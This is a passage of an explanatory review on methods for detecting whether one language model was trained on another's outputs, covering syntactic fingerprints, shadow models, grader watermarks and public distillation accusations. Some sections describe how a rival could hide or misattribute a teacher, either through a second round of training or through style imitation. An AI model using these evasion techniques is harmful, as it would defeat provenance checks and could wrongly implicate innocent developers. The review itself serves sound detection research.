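Judging by effect size also requires a cut-off, which the tester has to justify using the controls. A cut-off at a gap of 0.05 would flag none of the nine controls. But with so few controls, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, and the controls come from only two developers. Rawat and colleagues treat the character test as a cue, not as evidence that can stand alone, and they give similar warnings about their results for QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, whose possible teachers are unknown.

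## Working from text alone after further training: syntactic fingerprints

Reference-based detection needs token probabilities from the suspect model and a checkpoint from before the alleged copying. An outsider who suspects a commercial chatbot usually has neither, and the developer has often trained the model further before releasing it. Several researchers therefore try to identify the teacher model from the suspect's writing alone, mainly from its grammar. Their methods don't require a watermark, but they also have no secret key or random training order from which to derive a p-value, so their error rates are measured by experiment and have no proven guarantee.

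### Grammar carries over better than word overlap

Students pick up a recognisable way of writing from their teachers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a Qwen base model on a Llama model's answers and another on a Gemma model's answers. A classifier told the two students' answers apart 98.9% of the time. However, it had been trained on the students' own text. A tester looking for an unknown teacher has a harder task, because the only labelled text available comes from the candidate teachers.

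Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) took the first step towards solving this problem in *Who Taught You That?*. They trained students based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to summarise texts, answer questions with reasoning, and follow general instructions. The candidate teachers were five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

Scores for shared words and similar meaning did barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.52. (The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a score separates two groups across all thresholds. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.) Checking which candidate teacher gave the student's text the highest probability didn't help either. Gemma, for example, gave low probability to film-review summaries by its own student.

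Wadhwa and colleagues then replaced every word with its part of speech. They took this idea from *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024), which defines a template as a sequence of part-of-speech tags that recurs at least a set number of times in a body of text. In that paper's example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share almost no words but follow the same template: determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

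Wadhwa and colleagues extracted the 50 most common four-tag templates from the teachers' text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by its templates, then applied it to the students' text. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with 1,000 test texts, where guessing would score 20%.

| Student's task | Single words | Sequences of up to four words | Part-of-speech templates |
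|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 45% | 58% | 60% |
| Medical summaries | 53% | 68% | 71% |
| Film-review summaries | 37% | 44% | 54% |
| Common-sense questions | 41% | 56% | 69% |
| Science questions | 36% | 48% | 51% |
| Questions about physical relationships | 29% | 50% | 59% |
| General instructions | 46% | 56% | 55% |

Templates did best on six of the seven tasks, but led word sequences by only two or three points on three of them. Word choice therefore also helps identify the teacher, if a classifier first learns which phrases are distinctive. Words are much more useful than grammar for the easier task of naming the model that wrote a text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) identified the right one of eight models 80% of the time from words and 61% of the time from grammar and related features. Perhaps students keep more of their own vocabulary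 than of their own sentence patterns, but nobody has tested this directly.

An accuracy of 71% is far too low to support an accusation, and Wadhwa and colleagues themselves call the practical implications unclear. Their classifier also has to choose one of the five candidates even if the real teacher is not among them, which can be misleading. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's answers and then tested it on them, it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

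Two models can also use similar grammar without either having been trained on the other's outputs. Shaib and colleagues found that about three quarters of the templates in one model's output were among the common patterns in its pretraining data. Models trained on similar web pages may therefore share many templates.

### How SCOUT names a teacher or abstains

Jang and colleagues call their competing method SCOUT. The tester sends the same $N$ prompts to the suspect $S$ and to $K$ candidate teachers, and needs only the text of their answers. The method has six steps:

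1. Software tags every word in the first 2,000 characters of each answer and counts all runs of three, four or five tags. "Let me check the answer" becomes verb, pronoun, verb, determiner, noun. It contains three runs of three tags, two of four and one of five. Punctuation and formatting symbols get tags too.
2. The tester averages each candidate's counts over all the prompts. This average is the candidate's profile.
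3. The tester removes patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates. For each pattern, the standard deviation of its rate across candidates is divided by its mean rate, and the 15% of patterns with the lowest ratios drop out.
4. For each prompt $i$, the tester computes the distance $\delta_i(S,T_k)$ between the suspect's answer and the profile of candidate $T_k$. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts.
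5. The tester standardizes the distances, using the other candidates as a comparison group:

$$Z(S,T_k)=\frac{1}{\sigma_k N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T_k)-\mu_i(T_k)\big].$$

Here $\mu_i(T_k)$ is the average distance from the other candidates' answers to the profile of $T_k$ on the same prompt, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of those distances across all prompts.
6. The candidate with the lowest $Z$ is the likely teacher. If the gap to the second-lowest is below a threshold $\tau$, the tester abstains. The tester sets $\tau$ using students whose teachers are known.

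The patterns often correspond to visible habits, such as Llama's step headings. Qwen-3-8B keeps writing "Let me", and gpt-oss-120B writes clipped phrases such as "Thus answer:". Rawat and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its mathematics answers.

Some of this signal comes from formatting. When Jang and colleagues stripped formatting and mathematical symbols from the mathematics answers, nine of Qwen's ten most characteristic patterns stayed the same, but none of Llama's did. All 19 students in that trial still wrote more like their teachers than their base models had. The signal therefore doesn't depend on symbols alone, though it still reflects style.

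### An example with three candidates

Suppose the candidates are A, B and C, and the threshold is 0.3. The invented numbers below are averages over all the prompts.

| Candidate | Suspect's distance | Other candidates' average distance | Spread $\sigma_k$ | Score $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.1 |

SCOUT names A, even though the suspect is nearest to B in raw distance. B's style is generic, and the other candidates are close to it as well. A's style is more distinctive, and the suspect is much closer to A than the other candidates are. After standardization, A has the lowest score, 0.6 below B's.

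Suppose a second suspect has distances of 0.53, 0.38 and 0.50. Its scores are about −0.13, −0.20 and 0. B leads by only 0.07, so SCOUT abstains.

A third suspect shows a weakness in the rule. Its distances of 0.70, 0.42 and 0.70 give scores of +1.0, +0.2 and +1.0. SCOUT selects B because the gap is 0.8, even though this suspect is slightly further from B than the other candidates usually are and resembles A and C even less. Requiring a negative score as well as a large gap would prevent this kind of error, but the published rule doesn't include that condition.

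### Twelve descendants of R1

Jang and colleagues tested whether a teacher's style survives further training. They started with two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, then collected twelve published models that other developers had made by training those two further. Ten of the twelve were trained with rewards or self-play and no new answers from R1. The other two were trained on more of R1's answers.

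The pool had ten candidates, including R1. The researchers used 200 prompts from each of four collections, two of math problems and two of conversational requests. In this trial, every method had to name a candidate. The table shows how many of the twelve descendants each method attributed to R1.

| Method | OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | s1 (mathematics) | OASST1 (conversation) | Dolly (conversation) |
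|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reference-based, checkpoint from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Reference-based, checkpoint already distilled from R1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Template classifier by Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The reference-based method matched SCOUT on mathematics when its reference was the checkpoint from before distillation. When the reference was already distilled, R1's influence was present in both models and mostly cancelled out, so the comparison reflected the later training. An outsider could easily choose the wrong checkpoint, because a developer may not disclose which one came before distillation.

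SCOUT also needed few queries. With five prompts, it attributed an average of 10.7 descendants to R1 on OpenMathInstruct and 11.7 on Dolly.

These results are good evidence that R1's style can survive reinforcement learning, but the twelve successes are not independent, because all the descendants come from two parent models and one teacher. A method that always output "R1" would also have scored twelve out of twelve. SCOUT passed a check against this, since it never identified R1 as the teacher of the two Qwen base models from before the distillation. However, those base models had not learned R1's long style of reasoning. A better control would be a model that had learned to reason at length without training on R1's answers, and the trial included none.

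The conversation results also depend on how many patterns the tester filters out. On OASST1, SCOUT attributed all twelve descendants to R1 when it removed 10% or 15% of the patterns, but only five at 5% and one each at 0% and 25%. On mathematics, it attributed all twelve at every setting tried.

### Detection and false calls

Jang and colleagues tested abstention immediately after distillation, on students whose training they controlled. The teachers, candidate pool and scoring followed the reference-based trials. A detection required the test to name the right teacher on both prompt collections. A false call occurred if a substitute was named on both collections after the true teacher was removed from the pool.

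| Students | Detected | False calls | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 trained on mathematics, 1.5 to 4 billion parameters | 18 | 0 | 1.000 (1.000 to 1.000) |
| 19 trained on conversation, 1.5 to 4 billion parameters | 15 | 0 | 0.970 (0.917 to 1.000) |
| 21 trained on mathematics, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 18 | 0 | 0.993 (0.973 to 1.000) |

SCOUT made no false calls even when the threshold was set using only students of other teachers, the setting where the reference-based test did worst. But its decisions became less accurate. On the smaller mathematics students, it correctly named a teacher or abstained in 58 of 76 cases, down from 74.

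Resampling 19 students with a perfect record always gives a perfect record, so the interval from 1.000 to 1.000 is not evidence of certainty. Even with no false calls among all 59 students, the true rate of false calls could be about 5%, and that limit assumes the students are independent trials, although they share three teachers. As in the reference-based trials, none of the negative cases was a model trained without any other model's answers.

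The p-values give no extra assurance. SCOUT used the same significance test as the reference-based method. On a single prompt collection, a wrong teacher had a corrected p-value of $7.6\times10^{-16}$. The overall procedure avoided a false call only because the two collections didn't both give a significant result for the same candidate.

The number of false calls also depends on the filter setting. When Jang and colleagues removed 25% of the patterns instead of 15%, false calls among the smaller mathematics students rose from none to 13 of 19, or to all 19 if the threshold came from students of other teachers. At 50% there were again none. They describe 10% to 15% as a stable region and used 15% for all their main results. But they identified that region on the same students, so the absence of false calls at 15% needs to be confirmed on new students.

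### What the candidates cannot reveal about the suspect

Jang and colleagues also prove a limit on any correction that uses only the candidates. They split the distance between suspect $S$ and candidate $k$ into three parts:

$$d(S,k)=t(S,k)+a(S,k)+b(k).$$

The first part, $t$, reflects the teacher the tester wants to find. The middle part, $a$, is an affinity between this suspect and this candidate that has some other cause, such as a shared base model. The last part, $b$, is the same for every suspect, like B's general closeness to all of them in the example above.

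The correction for candidate $k$ is the same for every suspect, because it is computed only from the distances between candidates. It can therefore remove $b$, but it can remove $a$ only when $a$, divided by the candidate's spread, is the sum of a term that depends only on the suspect and a term that depends only on the candidate. An affinity between one suspect and one candidate doesn't have that form.

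The first suspect in the example might therefore never have trained on A's answers. If its pretraining data overlapped so much with A's that its distance from A fell from 0.55 to 0.40, its score would still be −1.0, and SCOUT would still identify A. So a positive result shows that the suspect's style is unusually close to A's compared with the rest of the pool. Shared data or shared weights could also explain this, and a tester without an earlier checkpoint can't easily rule them out.

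### Sibling models in the pool

Standardization works best when the candidates are clearly different. Jang and colleagues tested similar candidates using seven public models trained on R1's answers. For each model, the correct answer was still R1, but they added the other six models, which had a similar style, to the original pool of ten candidates.

SCOUT identified R1 for all seven models with the original pool, but for only one with the larger pool. Every other text-only method also dropped to one out of seven, while the reference-based method, given the right checkpoints, still identified six.

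Closely related models are hard to distinguish even from their own text. Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models and, for most pairs, identified the right one 55% to 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. A tester working from text alone can perhaps say that a suspect model's text resembles the R1 family's, but not which member's outputs it was trained on. This matters in a dispute because a company may have a licence to train on one member's answers but not on another's. Leaving the other family members out of the candidate pool would produce a confident answer without showing which member was the source.

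### A second teacher can hide the first

Reinforcement learning left R1's style recognisable, but further supervised training on a second teacher's answers can replace the first teacher's style with the second's. Jang and colleagues retrained each of 18 students on answers from two different teachers, in separate runs, for a total of 36 cases. This second round of training used 800 answers.

SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 of the 36 cases after 5% of the second round, or about 40 answers. It did so in 33 cases after 15%, and in all 36 from 25% onwards. When 18 students instead received more answers from their original teacher, the result never changed.

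The researchers then tested whether SCOUT could still detect the first teacher. In a separate set of 18 cases with 1,000 new answers each, they removed the second teacher from the pool and ran SCOUT on the three remaining candidates. SCOUT identified the first teacher in all 18 cases after 2% of the second round, but in only six by the end, the number expected from guessing.

A rival could exploit this by training on a forbidden teacher first and then on a few hundred answers from a model whose licence allows it. The second round of training raised median accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 14 percentage points when the second teacher was stronger than the first, and lowered it by 11 and 14 points when the second teacher was weaker. The experiment had no students trained only on the second teacher, so it is unclear how much of the first teacher's benefit remained.

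Watermark Basin Alignment showed a similar contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised training on other text. For SCOUT, Jang and colleagues give a general reason why the loss may be impossible to reverse. If two training histories produce answer distributions at total variation distance $v$, no text-only test can distinguish them with average accuracy above $(1+v)/2$. For $v=0.1$, the limit is 55%. An abstention from SCOUT therefore means only that the current text doesn't single out a candidate. The suspect may still have trained on a candidate's outputs earlier.

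### When one model writes in another's style

A rival can also disguise the source at the start by asking the teacher to write like a different model. Style can shift even without training. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model that continues another model's conversation drifts towards that model's style.

*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, a LessWrong post by Ziqian Zhong, tests whether a teacher's claimed identity also passes to its students. Zhong collected several teachers' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed every example that mentioned an AI model or company, and trained open models on the rest. When asked who they were, students of Claude often said they were Claude. One 32-billion-parameter base model did so 2.8% of the time after training on human-written answers and 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's.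 Zhong attributes this to an association between Claude's writing style and its name that the models had already learned from web text.

Rewriting Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of three models. Zhong thinks asking a model directly about its identity gives weak evidence, and is unsure whether the training effect could help detect distillation.

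Other researchers then separated the model that wrote the training answers from the model whose style it imitated. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another, either by name or from three anonymous examples, and trained three open models on the results, producing 36 students. To measure whose style each student had picked up, they used a classifier that could tell the three teachers' normal answers apart with 82% accuracy.

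The students' writing moved towards the imitated model by an average of 10.6 percentage points on the classifier's scale, but in 35 of the 36 cases the classifier still gave the largest share to the model that had actually written the answers. The students' claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2).

A test based on style would therefore usually have identified the right teacher in this experiment, but probably because the imitation was incomplete. The shift was larger when the teacher saw examples than when it received only a name. When Gemini imitated GPT-4o from examples, the shift averaged about 30 points over three training runs per student. A rival who supplied better examples, or chose only the most convincing answers, might increase the shift enough to implicate the wrong company.

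This is one blog post with three teachers, 1,000 answers per student and mostly one training run per condition. It gives reasonable evidence that a student's style can fail to match the origin of its training data, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would mislead a real test. The post also didn't use SCOUT, whose part-of-speech patterns may be harder or easier to imitate than the features the post's classifier relied on.

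## Comparing a suspect with models trained to serve as controls

SCOUT and reference-based detection set their thresholds using students of known teachers, so they provide little information about models that learned from no teacher. A tester can train such models, or collect existing ones, to serve as controls. The tester then measures the suspect and the controls in the same way, and if the suspect scores higher than every control, its rank gives a p-value.

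A decoy key comes from the same generator as the real key, but a control model and the suspect come from different developers. The p-value from comparing the suspect with the controls is therefore valid only if a suspect that wasn't trained on the other model's outputs would score as if it were another control.

### Training models with and without the teacher

*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, a three-page conference poster by Edward Chen and Yuntao Du, applies this idea to language models. It assumes that the owner has a log of the questions the suspect's developer sent to the teacher. The tester trains many small models, called shadow models, from the same base model to stand in for the suspect. Distilled shadows train to reproduce the teacher's step-by-step reasoning on the logged questions. Independent shadows train on the reference answers to the same questions, without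 any of the teacher's text. Each shadow trains on a random half of the questions.

To score a model, the tester feeds it the teacher's reasoning in a single pass and computes one of three signals for each question:

- the average log-probability the model gives the teacher's tokens
- the average entropy of its predictions, which measures how uncertain it is
- the share of positions where its most likely next token is the one the teacher wrote

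Chen and Du classify the last signal as black-box because it doesn't use probabilities, but a customer who sees only text would need a separate query for every position in every answer.

Some questions are easy for every model, so the raw signal is hard to interpret. For each question $i$, the tester therefore fits one normal distribution to the distilled shadows' values and another to the independent shadows' values. If model $f$ has the value $g_i$ on that question, the evidence is

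$$\lambda_i(f)=\log\frac{\text{density of }g_i\text{ among distilled shadows}}{\text{density of }g_i\text{ among independent shadows}}.$$

This step comes from the likelihood-ratio attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), which tests whether a model was trained on one specific example. Chen and Du add up the evidence from all the questions to get a score for the whole model, $\Lambda(f)=\sum_i\lambda_i(f)$, and rank the suspect's score among those of the independent shadow models.

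Suppose that on one question the distilled shadow models' log-probabilities average −0.97 and the independent ones' average −1.00, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. A suspect at −0.96 has a log-likelihood ratio of $\lambda=0.3$, so its value is only about 1.35 times as likely under the distilled distribution as under the independent one. Over 500 such questions, the sum of $\lambda$ would average +90 for distilled models and −90 for independent ones. If the questions were independent, the standard deviation of that sum would be about 13.

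A model's answers aren't independent, because its habits affect all of them, so scores vary more between models than they would if the answers were independent. Ranking the suspect among the control models allows for this because it compares whole models.

### Perfect separation in a narrow trial

The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all the shadows and suspects started from Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and Du used 500 questions and trained 50 shadows of each kind. Single questions barely separated the two groups (AUC of 0.64 to 0.67), but the totals separated them completely with any of the three signals. At a significance level of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one.

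Chen and Du also report a false-positive rate for each number of shadows. They test each independent shadow against a threshold set by the others, and get 20% with five shadows, 10% with ten and 2% with fifty. These figures don't measure how innocent models behave. Exactly one of any 50 different scores is higher than all the others, so the procedure always gives 1/50 with fifty shadows.

The ranking is also slightly uneven because the tester scores the suspect against distributions fitted to all 50 shadows of each kind, but scores each shadow against distributions fitted without it. Exact exchangeability requires scoring the suspect and the controls the same way, for example against distributions fitted to a separate set of shadows. The effect is probably small with 50 shadows.

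A more serious problem is that the independent shadows were all trained on reference answers, while the distilled ones were trained on a language model's reasoning. A suspect that learned to reason from human-written solutions, or from a different model that its developer had permission to use, fits neither group. It might predict the teacher's reasoning better than all 50 controls only because it has learned to write long explanations. The trial had no shadows trained on another model's reasoning, which would have shown how often this happens.

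The researchers also tested suspects trained on reworded reasoning, this time with 20 shadows of each kind. Scores fell when the teacher did the rewording and fell further when a Mistral model did it, which put these suspects in the gap between the two groups of shadows. The test still flagged all of them at the 5% level.

The results are preliminary. Chen and Du acknowledge that training shadows of a frontier model would be expensive, that the owner may not have the right log, and that the developer of a real suspect model may have used a different training procedure.

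### A mark that travels through scores

A developer can also train a student model using a rival's model without copying any of its text. The student model writes several answers to each prompt, the rival's model grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Radioactive Feedback*, by Yuejia Li and colleagues, shows how the grading model's owner can leave a detectable mark in a student trained this way.

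The owner chooses a few features that each have two acceptable options, such as double or single quotation marks in Python code, or ending a solution with "Therefore" or "So", and then registers a preferred option for each. The grader is told to score an answer from 0 to 100 as usual, then add 5 points if the answer uses the preferred option and subtract 5 if it uses the other. It doesn't adjust answers whose initial score is below 60. The student's developer sees only the final score.

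Five points can have a large effect because the training scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The student writes 16 answers per prompt, and the software subtracts the group's average from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers deserve 80, and half use double quotation marks, the preferred option. Those eight score 85 and the other eight score 75, which the software converts to +1 and −1. Scores of 100 and 0 would also have become +1 and −1. The five points matter much less when the answers differ a lot in quality, and they can't reverse the order of two answers whose ordinary scores differ by more than ten points.

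Li and colleagues first marked one feature at a time. A Llama student trained on the marked scores used the preferred option 18 to 65 percentage points more often than one trained on ordinary scores. For a small Qwen student, the increase was 6 to 12 points. When they marked four features together, the shift was 8 to 15 points. Students learned about as well from the marked scores as from the ordinary ones.

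### Eight marked models and 100 controls

The test sends the suspect up to 500 prompts for each of the four features. A correct answer counts +1 if it uses the preferred option and −1 if it uses the other, while wrong or unclear answers count zero. The model's score is the average over all prompts, given here in percentage points.

The researchers trained 100 controls for each of two settings. Of each 100, 50 were clean controls trained on ordinary scores, and 50 were sham controls trained on scores that contained an equally strong preference about four different features. The sham controls are there to check that the test responds to this owner's preferences and not to hidden preferences in general.

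| | Llama setting | Qwen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Grader | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-6 Astra |
| Marked features | Writing and coding conventions | Solution strategies, such as geometry with or without coordinates |
| Lowest score of four marked models | 6.60 | 6.60 |
| Highest score of 100 controls | 1.15 | 1.50 |
| Highest score of 20 models from another family | 1.00 | 1.10 |

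All eight marked models scored above every control in their setting, so each has p = 1/101. Even with only 100 prompts per feature (400 in total), the lowest-scoring marked model scored 2.25 points above the highest-scoring control in the Llama setting and 0.75 points above it in the Qwen setting.

None of the 40 models from other families crossed the threshold. This is limited evidence because the models are 20 training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all using the same prompts and training method as the controls. Changing the base model once in each setting caused no false alarm, but these runs don't show whether different data or a different training method would cause one.

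That matters because other developers have their own habits. Suppose the owner prefers double quotation marks, and an innocent developer runs all its training code through Black, a popular Python formatter that uses double quotation marks by default. If a quarter of the prompts concern quotation marks, and 60% of those answers are correct and use double ones, this habit alone adds 15 points to the model's score, while the threshold in the Llama setting is 1.15. The other three features might cancel this out, but they might not. Solution strategies seem less vulnerable to this problem.

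Li and colleagues also rescored the marked models' answers with some of the preferences reversed. The average score fell to zero when two of the four were reversed and became negative when more were. They take this as evidence that the students learned this owner's preferences, but the scoring formula produces the same pattern for any model with a positive score, including one that was not trained on the owner's outputs.

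The owner could do without control models by drawing the preferences at random. An innocent model's habits would then be independent of the draw, as with a watermark key. Li and colleagues chose their preferences explicitly. Even a random draw could not have given them a p-value below 1/16, because four two-way preferences allow only 16 combinations. Ten would allow 1,024, giving a p-value of about 0.001 if the student picked up all ten.

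In the Qwen setting, further training on ordinary conversations reduced the effect only from 15.4 to 15.2 points. Training on a balanced mix of the marked features lowered it to 7.2, and rewarding the opposite preferences lowered it to 1.8. A rival would need to know the marked features to build the balanced mix, and the owner's preferences to reward their opposites.

### Using a few existing models

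Training 100 controls takes a lot of compute, so some tests use a few existing models instead. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. Its method, DistillTrace, needs only text from the suspect, because the teacher scores it. A student's answers should have high probability under its teacher. For each query, the tester averages the log-odds that the teacher assigns to the tokens in the suspect's answer, then subtracts the same average for the answers of four reference models. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the differences from 200 queries gives a p-value.

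The researchers trained 64 students from four teachers, four datasets and four smaller models. DistillTrace reached an AUC of 0.85. It detected 33% of the students at a measured false-positive rate of 1%, but 10% when the suspect's sampling settings changed. Fingerprinting methods designed to find modified copies of a model did no better than chance.

The null hypothesis of the Wilcoxon test is that the teacher assigns the suspect's answers no higher likelihood than those of the four references. A model never trained on the teacher's outputs would violate it if it wrote plainer, more predictable sentences than the references, and with enough queries the p-value would become tiny. If the tester instead ranked the suspect among the four references, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/5. The 1% false-positive rate that Huang and colleagues measured on models known to be unrelated is much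 stronger evidence than the p-value.

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, study image classifiers and image generators. The tester has the student's weights and can query the candidate teachers. For classifiers, the tester generates artificial images that the student classifies confidently, then picks the teacher whose outputs on them are closest to the student's. With 100 images and the better of two scores, the tester identified the right teacher for 89% of students when there were four candidates and 79% when there were three. For ten public image generators with three candidate teachers, accuracy reached 100%.

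These figures measure how well the method picks the right teacher when that teacher is among the candidates. They are not detection rates, and they don't show how often the method would flag an innocent developer's model.

Shi and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version on the image generators. They paired each of the ten students with its true teacher and two wrong ones, and tested whether the two models' outputs in each pair were statistically independent. At the 5% significance level, accuracy was 86% with 50 inputs and 80% with 100, while answering "no" every time would score 67%.

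The drop in accuracy with more inputs is a warning sign. The reported average accuracy and F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) imply a false-positive rate of roughly 4% with 10 inputs, 13% with 50 and 25% with 100, all at a nominal 5%. Two image generators trained on similar pictures are not independent even if neither learned from the other, so more data makes the test more likely to reject independence and wrongly flag such a pair.

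### When an innocent suspect differs from the controls

Older work on image classifiers shows that unrepresentative controls can mislead a tester. Dataset inference, a method from 2021, tests whether a suspect model derives from an owner's private training data. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) reports that the innocent model in the original evaluation was trained on the same data as the test's scoring component. When the researchers tried a model trained on new data resembling the owner's, the method flagged it as stolen, and its confidence rose as they gave it more samples. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports the same failure after randomly splitting a standard image dataset in half. The method classified a model trained on one half as stolen from the owner of the other half.

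For language models, there are at least three ways in which an innocent suspect can differ from the controls:

- **Base model.** A model built on a much larger base predicts almost any text better, including the teacher's. Ranked among 3-billion-parameter shadows, it could look distilled.
- **Training data.** A model trained on another source of long reasoning may predict the teacher's reasoning better than one trained on reference answers.
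- **Training method.** More passes through the data, or adjusting all the weights instead of a small added set, can change how confident a model is in any text.

Even a moderate difference between the controls and innocent models like the suspect can greatly raise the false-positive rate. Suppose the controls' scores follow a normal distribution, and innocent models like the suspect score two standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. Such a model has about a 41% chance of outscoring all 50 controls, although the nominal false-positive rate is 2%. If the difference is one standard deviation, the chance is about 13%. Adding more controls of the same kind makes the reported p-value even more misleading. With 999 controls and a difference of two standard deviations, the nominal rate is 0.1%, but the actual rate is about 12%.

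The likelihood ratio can wrongly indicate distillation when a suspect predicts the teacher's text badly. Suppose that on one question the distilled shadows average −0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the independent shadows average −1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A weak innocent model at −1.30 is far below both groups, but because the distilled group is more spread out, the calculated likelihood of this value is about 250 times as high for a distilled model. Using the same standard deviation for both groups would prevent this.

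A tester who knows the suspect's base model can reduce these problems by training controls from it. The tester can also train several groups of controls, using different kinds of innocent data and training methods, then rank the suspect within each group and report the largest p-value. That p-value is valid if an innocent suspect would be exchangeable with the controls in at least one group, even if the tester doesn't know which. But each group needs enough controls to make a small p-value possible. In *Radioactive Feedback*, the two groups of models from another family had 20 members each, so neither could give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048.

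If the suspect is a closed commercial model, outsiders usually don't know its base model, data or training method. Nikolić and colleagues recommend choosing controls from the same subject area and language as the candidate parent. This is sensible but covers only the most visible differences.

### Why more certainty needs more models

As with decoy keys, a test with M controls can't give a p-value below 1/(M+1), even if the controls match the suspect perfectly. A suspect that scores far above every control therefore gets the same p-value as one that scores just above them all.

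Reaching a lower p-value requires training many more controls. *Radioactive Feedback* used about 20 million graded answers to train its 100 controls in the Llama setting. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 controls and about 200 million answers, and those controls would cover only one base model and one training method.

A fixed group of controls can also have an above-average false-positive rate by chance, and Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the rate across such groups. If the tester flags only suspects that beat all 100 controls, the rate averages about 1%, but it has a 13% chance of exceeding 2% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

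A tester could get a smaller p-value by fitting a normal distribution to the controls' scores. A suspect that scored ten standard deviations above their average would then get $p\approx10^{-23}$. Chen and Du are right not to do this, because 50 scores are too few to show whether the normal distribution still holds that far out.

The likelihood-ratio attack relies on fitted distributions to reach very low error rates, but its actual rates can be much higher than the nominal ones. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) trained 256 image classifiers with the same method and treated each in turn as the target, setting its threshold using only the other 255. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate for models trained with standard precautions against overfitting averaged 0.033%, or 33 times the nominal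 rate, and varied widely between targets. These rates count individual images, not whole models, so they don't carry over directly to distillation tests, but the gap appeared even though the targets and controls were as alike as a tester could hope for.

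## Accusations against released models: what evidence has been offered

In 2026, US companies and government agencies publicly accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models. Most of these accusations claim both that a company collected a teacher's answers and that it trained its own models on them. The teacher's owner can support the first claim from its own records, because every request passes through its servers. The second claim concerns what happened on another company's computers, so it needs evidence from the finished model, internal documents or people who worked there. The public evidence is much stronger for collection than for training.

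### Anthropic's February accusation

The most detailed account of output collection is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic says three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewrites of politically sensitive questions | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
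| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by AI agents, tool use | request metadata, infrastructure, timing against MiniMax's public product plans |

Anthropic also used IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A link to named employees is fairly specific evidence, but Anthropic describes these indicators without publishing the logs, so outsiders can't check the links.

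Even the smallest of these collections, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, would be large enough to matter. Chang and colleagues substantially improved a small model at mathematics with 1,900 worked answers, about one-eightieth as many.

The MiniMax case comes closest to evidence of training. Anthropic says it noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The 13 million exchanges are far more than a developer normally needs to compare a rival's model with its own, so it is reasonable to infer that MiniMax wanted training data. The timing doesn't show how much of that data MiniMax kept or used to train the released model.

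Some of the alleged uses would also train a student model on little of Claude's writing. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, so that the scores could guide reinforcement learning. The student's training data may then contain no answers written by Claude, and a test for Claude's style could find nothing even if the accusation is true.

### Other reports of collection

Google and OpenAI made similar complaints about the collection of model outputs in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. In April, a White House memo quoted by ASIS International also made a claim about collection, alleging coordinated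 campaigns to extract capabilities from American models.

On 30 September, OpenAI published a more specific case. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models, which customers normally can't see. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI says that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it is unsure whether all the activity is related.

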